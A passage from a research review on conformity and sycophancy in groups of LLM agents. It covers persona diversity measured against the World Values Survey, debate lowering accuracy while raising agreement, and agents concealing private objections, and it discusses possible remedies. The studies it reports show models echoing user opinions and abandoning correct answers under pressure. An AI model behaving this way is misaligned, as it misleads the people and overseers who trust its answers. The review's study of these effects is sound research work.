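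But Kumarappan and Mujoo used factual questions, and models may respond differently when the subject is opinion. Yang and colleagues found that learning from example conversations made all three models less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected, but more likely to echo a user's opinions. The rate of echoing rose from about 72% to between 80% and 92%. The national personas were discussing opinions, so the results on factual questions may understate how much training contributed to their behaviour.

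Some direct evidence links conformity to sycophancy. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that a remedy for conformity also reduced sycophancy. When they added one dissenting answer to a user's mistaken suggestion, the tuned version of Llama-3-8B agreed with the user 12% of the time instead of 25%, even though the dissenting answer was also wrong. Zhang and Chen measured both behaviours in 15 models and found that models more prone to one tended to be more prone to the other (R² = 0.31, p = 0.03). In three models they examined internally, pressure from a user and pressure from a group shifted the activations in similar directions.

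An R² of 0.31 leaves more than two-thirds of the variation between models unexplained. Zhang and Chen also compared both kinds of pressure with a neutral prompt, not with a prompt containing a wrong answer attributed to no one. The similar shifts may therefore be a response to the asserted answer rather than a sign of sensitivity to people or groups.

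## Do newer models do it too, and can a group of agents be relied on?

No one appears to have published a repeat of the original experiment on a newer model. Papers that cite it, such as *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025), treat its findings as background. Tests of related claims suggest that groups of newer agents also show too little variety of opinion, but that discussion causes only part of the problem, because many personas are weak from the start. Agreement among such agents is poor evidence that an answer is right, or that real people would reach it.

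### Less variety than the countries they represent

The closest work on national personas uses the World Values Survey. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, put 223 of its questions to groups of five agents with Brazilian, Chinese, Mexican, Nigerian and New Zealand identities. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, and the researchers tested 18 models. To score a group's diversity, they measured the distance between the answers of each pair of agents:

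d = √Σ(xₖ − yₖ)² / √ΣΔₖ²

Here xₖ and yₖ are the two agents' answers to question k, numbered by their place on the scale, and Δₖ is the largest possible gap on that question. The group's score is the average over all pairs of agents, expressed out of 100. Unlike the entropy used in the original experiment, this score counts neighbouring answers as closer than distant ones.

The most common answers in the five real countries give a score of 44.07. The best group, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 36.12, and the worst, on Qwen2.5-32B, scored 20.44. Newer models were not reliably better, since GPT-5.4 scored 25.06 and the older GPT-5-mini scored 31.43. Even these scores may overstate how well the groups did, because random variation in a model's answers alone produced scores of 7 to 15.

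Across the 18 models, how well agents matched their own countries was almost uncorrelated with how much they differed from each other (r = −0.12). Agents running on Grok 3, for example, matched their countries well but gave similar answers to one another. Checking each persona against its country's polls, as in the original experiment, can therefore miss how similar the agents' answers are.

Xu and colleagues then showed each agent the other four agents' answers, without any arguments, and asked again. They did this with one model from each of six families. Diversity fell in all six, by 1.27 points on average, and did not recover over five rounds. Agents also generally matched their own countries slightly better. Both changes may have occurred because seeing other answers made the agents' own answers less random. The drop in diversity is small compared with the 8-point gap between even the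 best group and the human figure, which existed before any agent saw another's answer.

### Does the loss come from discussion or from weak personas?

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, tried to separate the two causes. They built about 1,200 personas from individual respondents to the World Values Survey. Each persona had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values. The personas chatted in pairs about topics such as retirement ages and water limits for farmers, and carried a summary of each chat into the next. Another model, Gemini-3-Flash, then judged which values each persona had expressed. The table uses the stricter of the study's two criteria.

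| Model | Expressed the assigned values in the first two chats | The same, without demographic details in the prompt | Drifted over the whole series |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 71.0% | 1.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.6% | 68.3% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 39.0% | 6.4% |

More than half of the personas therefore failed at the start, and few changed much afterwards. Removing age, country, religion and similar details helped, which suggests that the model's associations with those details competed with the values it was supposed to express. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the researchers tested this on only 82 personas, with a different mix of values from the full sample.

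The timing is also less clear than the title implies. By the end of its first two chats, a persona had already talked at length with people from other cultures, so any influence they had in those chats would be counted as a failure at the start. Drift is measured by comparing those two chats with the persona's whole history, which averages only about six chats and includes the first two. Both choices make weak personas look more important relative to later change.

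*Stable Personas* (2026) found that self-reports stayed steady in seven models, while the visible expression of strong and moderate personas declined over long conversations. The private answers in the original experiment are closer to self-reports, so they may have missed some fading in the agents' personas.

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) added the controls that the original experiment lacked. They had Korean personas discuss policy questions, such as whether environmental problems call for stricter penalties or voluntary efforts. Each group had six agents, three on each side, and every agent spoke once per round for three rounds. The researchers privately asked each agent for its position before the discussion and after every round. They tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, with reasoning switched off.

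Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides. But when the same agents spoke for three rounds and saw only their own earlier turns, the groups ended with nearly the same average split in five of the six models. Asking again with no speeches changed 16% of answers (5% to 30%, depending on the model). So a large part of the movement came from agents producing more text on the subject, whether or not anyone replied.

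The direction of the movement supports this. On six of seven questions, groups ended in similar places whether they had started unanimously for a position, unanimously against it, or evenly split. They seemed to return to a position the model already tended towards. Peers had some effect on individual groups, equivalent to about one agent in every three groups, mostly on the one question that had clearly divided the personas beforehand.

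In all six models, fewer agents switched sides when an opposing argument was attributed to "another participant" than when it had no source, so the agents were not especially deferential to each other. This agrees with Hu and Qu's finding that an asserted answer has most of its effect even when it isn't attributed to a speaker. When the same argument appeared as the agent's own previous turn, 81% to 93% of agents switched.

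Jang and colleagues also compared their agents with a panel of South Koreans who deliberated for three days in 2017 about whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who took a side, support for resuming was 59.3% before the session and 59.2% after it. The researchers built 498 agents for each model from the records of respondents to the poll's first survey. Before the agents received any information, their support ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, compared with 57% in the panel. After discussion, it was between 31% and 49%, so every model ended with a majority against resuming, unlike the panel. The simulation had no expert presentations or moderators, which may explain some of the difference in how opinions moved, but not the initial error.

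### Objections that agents keep to themselves

Jang and colleagues tracked private positions, so their results don't show whether agents hide their views in public. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) put 20 agents in each of 100 scenarios and gave 16 of the 20 a private objection to a policy. In one scenario, a neighbourhood association wanted to phase out petrol leaf blowers, and the objectors worried about the cost to small landscaping firms. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of the objectors did not openly oppose the policy in the discussion.

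YS calls this conformity, but its measure differs from the one in the original experiment. YS scored each statement with a keyword search and counted neutral statements as conforming. The agents also gave no second private answer about the policy, so some may have changed their minds. However, people who checked 100 of GPT-4o-mini's scenarios found more conformity than the keyword search did (70.1% against 57.8%).

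The instructions explain some of the silence. YS had told the objectors to share their thoughts "while fitting in" and described the rest of the group as supportive. With both removed, the range was 52% to 92%. The effect varied greatly between models. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 92.1% to 52.4%, Kimi-K2.7 hardly changed, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 79.0% to 89.3%.

YS concludes that the remaining conformity emerges from the interaction. The evidence is incomplete because the ablation removed only those two instructions. The prompt template also has a line about who had endorsed the policy, and YS designed these endorsements to discourage dissent through social pressure. Objectors also never spoke in public without first seeing what others had said, so some of the models may simply be diplomatic.

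Whatever the cause, the discussions misled even the agents taking part. YS asked objectors afterwards to estimate what share of the group privately opposed the policy. The true figure was 80%, but GPT-4o's agents guessed 49.4% on average and Kimi-K2.7's guessed 41.7%. A person reading the transcript to gauge the group's opinion could easily make the same mistake.

### What agreement is worth

A vote among agents helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 68% of the time. If four of them copy the fifth, the vote is unanimous and still right only 60% of the time. Discussion can improve answers by exposing mistakes, but it also makes the agents less independent.

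Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, measured both effects. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, giving difficult mathematics problems and academic questions to teams of ten identical agents. In the debates, agents read each other's answers and reasoning over two rounds of revision, then voted. In the control, agents also revised their answers twice and voted in the same way, but without seeing each other's answers. Agreement in the table is the share of agents that gave the team's most common answer.

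| Test and model | Accuracy: debate | Accuracy: self-correction | Agreement: debate | Agreement: self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 83.5% | 73.0% |
| Mathematics, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 42.3% | 55.2% |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 67.6% | 46.5% |
| Academic, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 90.1% | 81.7% |
| Academic, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 83.5% | 84.1% |
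| Academic, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 79.6% | 64.0% |

Debate was less accurate in every row, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. It also produced more agreement in four of the six rows. Someone who judged Qwen's academic answers by how many agents agreed would have trusted debate more, even though it was 6 percentage points less accurate. Debate also used more than twice as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), and up to 3.4 times as many.

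Teams often voted down a correct answer that one of their members had given. For Ministral on mathematics, at least one agent was right on 53.0% of problems after the debate, but the team was right on only 20.7%. Bertalanič and Fortuna take such gaps as evidence that teams discard correct answers under peer influence. But on the multiple-choice questions, some of the gap would exist without peer influence, since one agent in ten can pick the right option by luck.

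These were small, identical models with no personas. Other designs have done better, including two meant for cultural questions. Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, paired different models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and asked them whether the behaviour in a short story fitted the etiquette of a given country. The stories covered 75 countries, and the prompt included the relevant social rule. Alone, the models answered correctly about 67% of the time. The pairs averaged 76.3% after debating, with a larger model settling any disagreement. Accuracy was also slightly more even across cultural regions.

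However, the larger model, which judged the debate, scored 79.2% when it answered alone, higher than the debate's average. Part of the gain still came from the exchange between the agents, since both were right in 29.5% of cases before it and 63.7% after it, and the judge had no role at that stage. Ki and colleagues used no cultural personas, so their results show that different models can correct each other on questions with a known answer, but not that a persona can represent a country.

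Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, did use personas, and for the second purpose Baltaji and colleagues had in mind, a discussion before a chatbot answers its user. Five agents with Western, East Asian, African, Middle Eastern and South Asian personas answered questions about everyday customs, read each other's answers and looked for common ground, and another agent combined their replies. With GPT-4o and English questions, the share of answers judged free of cultural bias rose from 47.6% to 57.6%, averaged over eight judge models. When a panel of culturally prompted agents judged the answers by vote instead, the share rose from 69% to 86%. An ordinary debate without personas lowered the share under both methods of judging.

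The improvement is hard to interpret. The eight judges rated the same set of answers anywhere from 11% to 99% unbiased, and Tan and colleagues ran each test only once. More importantly, their measure favors neutral answers. The prompt told agents to turn culture-specific details into general principles, so an answer that left out every difference between cultures could score well. Xu and colleagues would count that convergence as a loss. It may suit a chatbot recommending a dish for a party but would ruin a simulated negotiation. Even by Tan and colleagues' own measure, a third round of discussion reduced the share of answers rated unbiased from 80% to 64% in a test with one judge.

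### What can be done about it?

Asking agents for their views in private is easy, but the timing matters. In the original debates, asking afterwards would have recovered few of the lone dissenters' views, because many had changed their answer by then. Asking before the discussion keeps the answers independent, but it also keeps any errors that the discussion would have corrected. Neither approach corrects a persona that misrepresents its country from the start.

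Telling the group what a private poll found is less dependable. YS inserted a message into the discussion saying that an anonymous poll had found 80% opposed, and counted how often open opposition then rose by more than 30 percentage points. This happened in 36% of Llama's scenarios, compared with 9% when the message only voiced one participant's doubts. For GPT-4o the poll message was less effective than the doubts (25% against 48%), and for Kimi-K2.7 neither message ever produced such a rise. Whoever runs the system would do better to count the private answers directly.

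Reminding agents of their starting position prevents change more effectively. In all six of Jang and colleagues' models, a one-line restatement greatly reduced the number of agents that switched sides. *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* proposes a similar method, which puts a structured record of an agent's beliefs in its prompt. But an agent may treat the reminder as an instruction. When Jang and colleagues told agents how their real counterparts had first answered in the reactor poll, the final results came closer to the panel's, mostly because the agents took the side they were given. That defeats the purpose of a simulation meant to find out who would change their mind.

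Mixing models helps because different models make different mistakes. In Ki and colleagues' pairs, at least one of the two models was right on 82% of the stories, about 15 percentage points more than a single model. The study didn't test pairs of identical models, so we can't tell how much of the benefit of debate came from mixing. Mixing increased the variety of values only slightly. Xu and colleagues compared all 1.89 million ways of assigning their 18 models to five agents, and the most diverse group scored 1.65 points above the best single-model group and about 6 points below the human figure. They let agents see each other's answers only in single-model groups, so we don't know whether mixed groups would keep their variety.

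Prompts that encourage independence have worked on some models and backfired on others. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested such prompts on BenchForm, a set of 3,299 reasoning questions that a model answers after six scripted peers. In one condition, the peers are right in earlier rounds and then all give the same wrong answer, while in another they are wrong at first and then right. The independence rate is the share of the questions a model answers correctly alone that it also answers correctly in both conditions. A model therefore scores lower if it rejects good advice or accepts bad advice.

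A prompt describing the model as an independent thinker raised Llama3-70B's rate from 28.6% to 40.0% and Qwen2-72B's from 57.6% to 68.6%. Asking the model to double-check its answer raised Llama's rate much further, to 68.5%, but barely changed Qwen's. It also made Qwen more likely to follow peers who had earned its trust and then gave a wrong answer, increasing the share of its correct answers lost in that condition from 30.5% to 45.0%.

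Planting a dissenter is no safer as a general remedy. When Weng and colleagues had one of the six peers disagree with the others, Qwen2-72B conformed more often, up from about 30% to 39.9%, while Llama3-70B conformed less. Both models date from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to how a current model would respond, and anyone who adopts such a prompt would have to test it on their own model.
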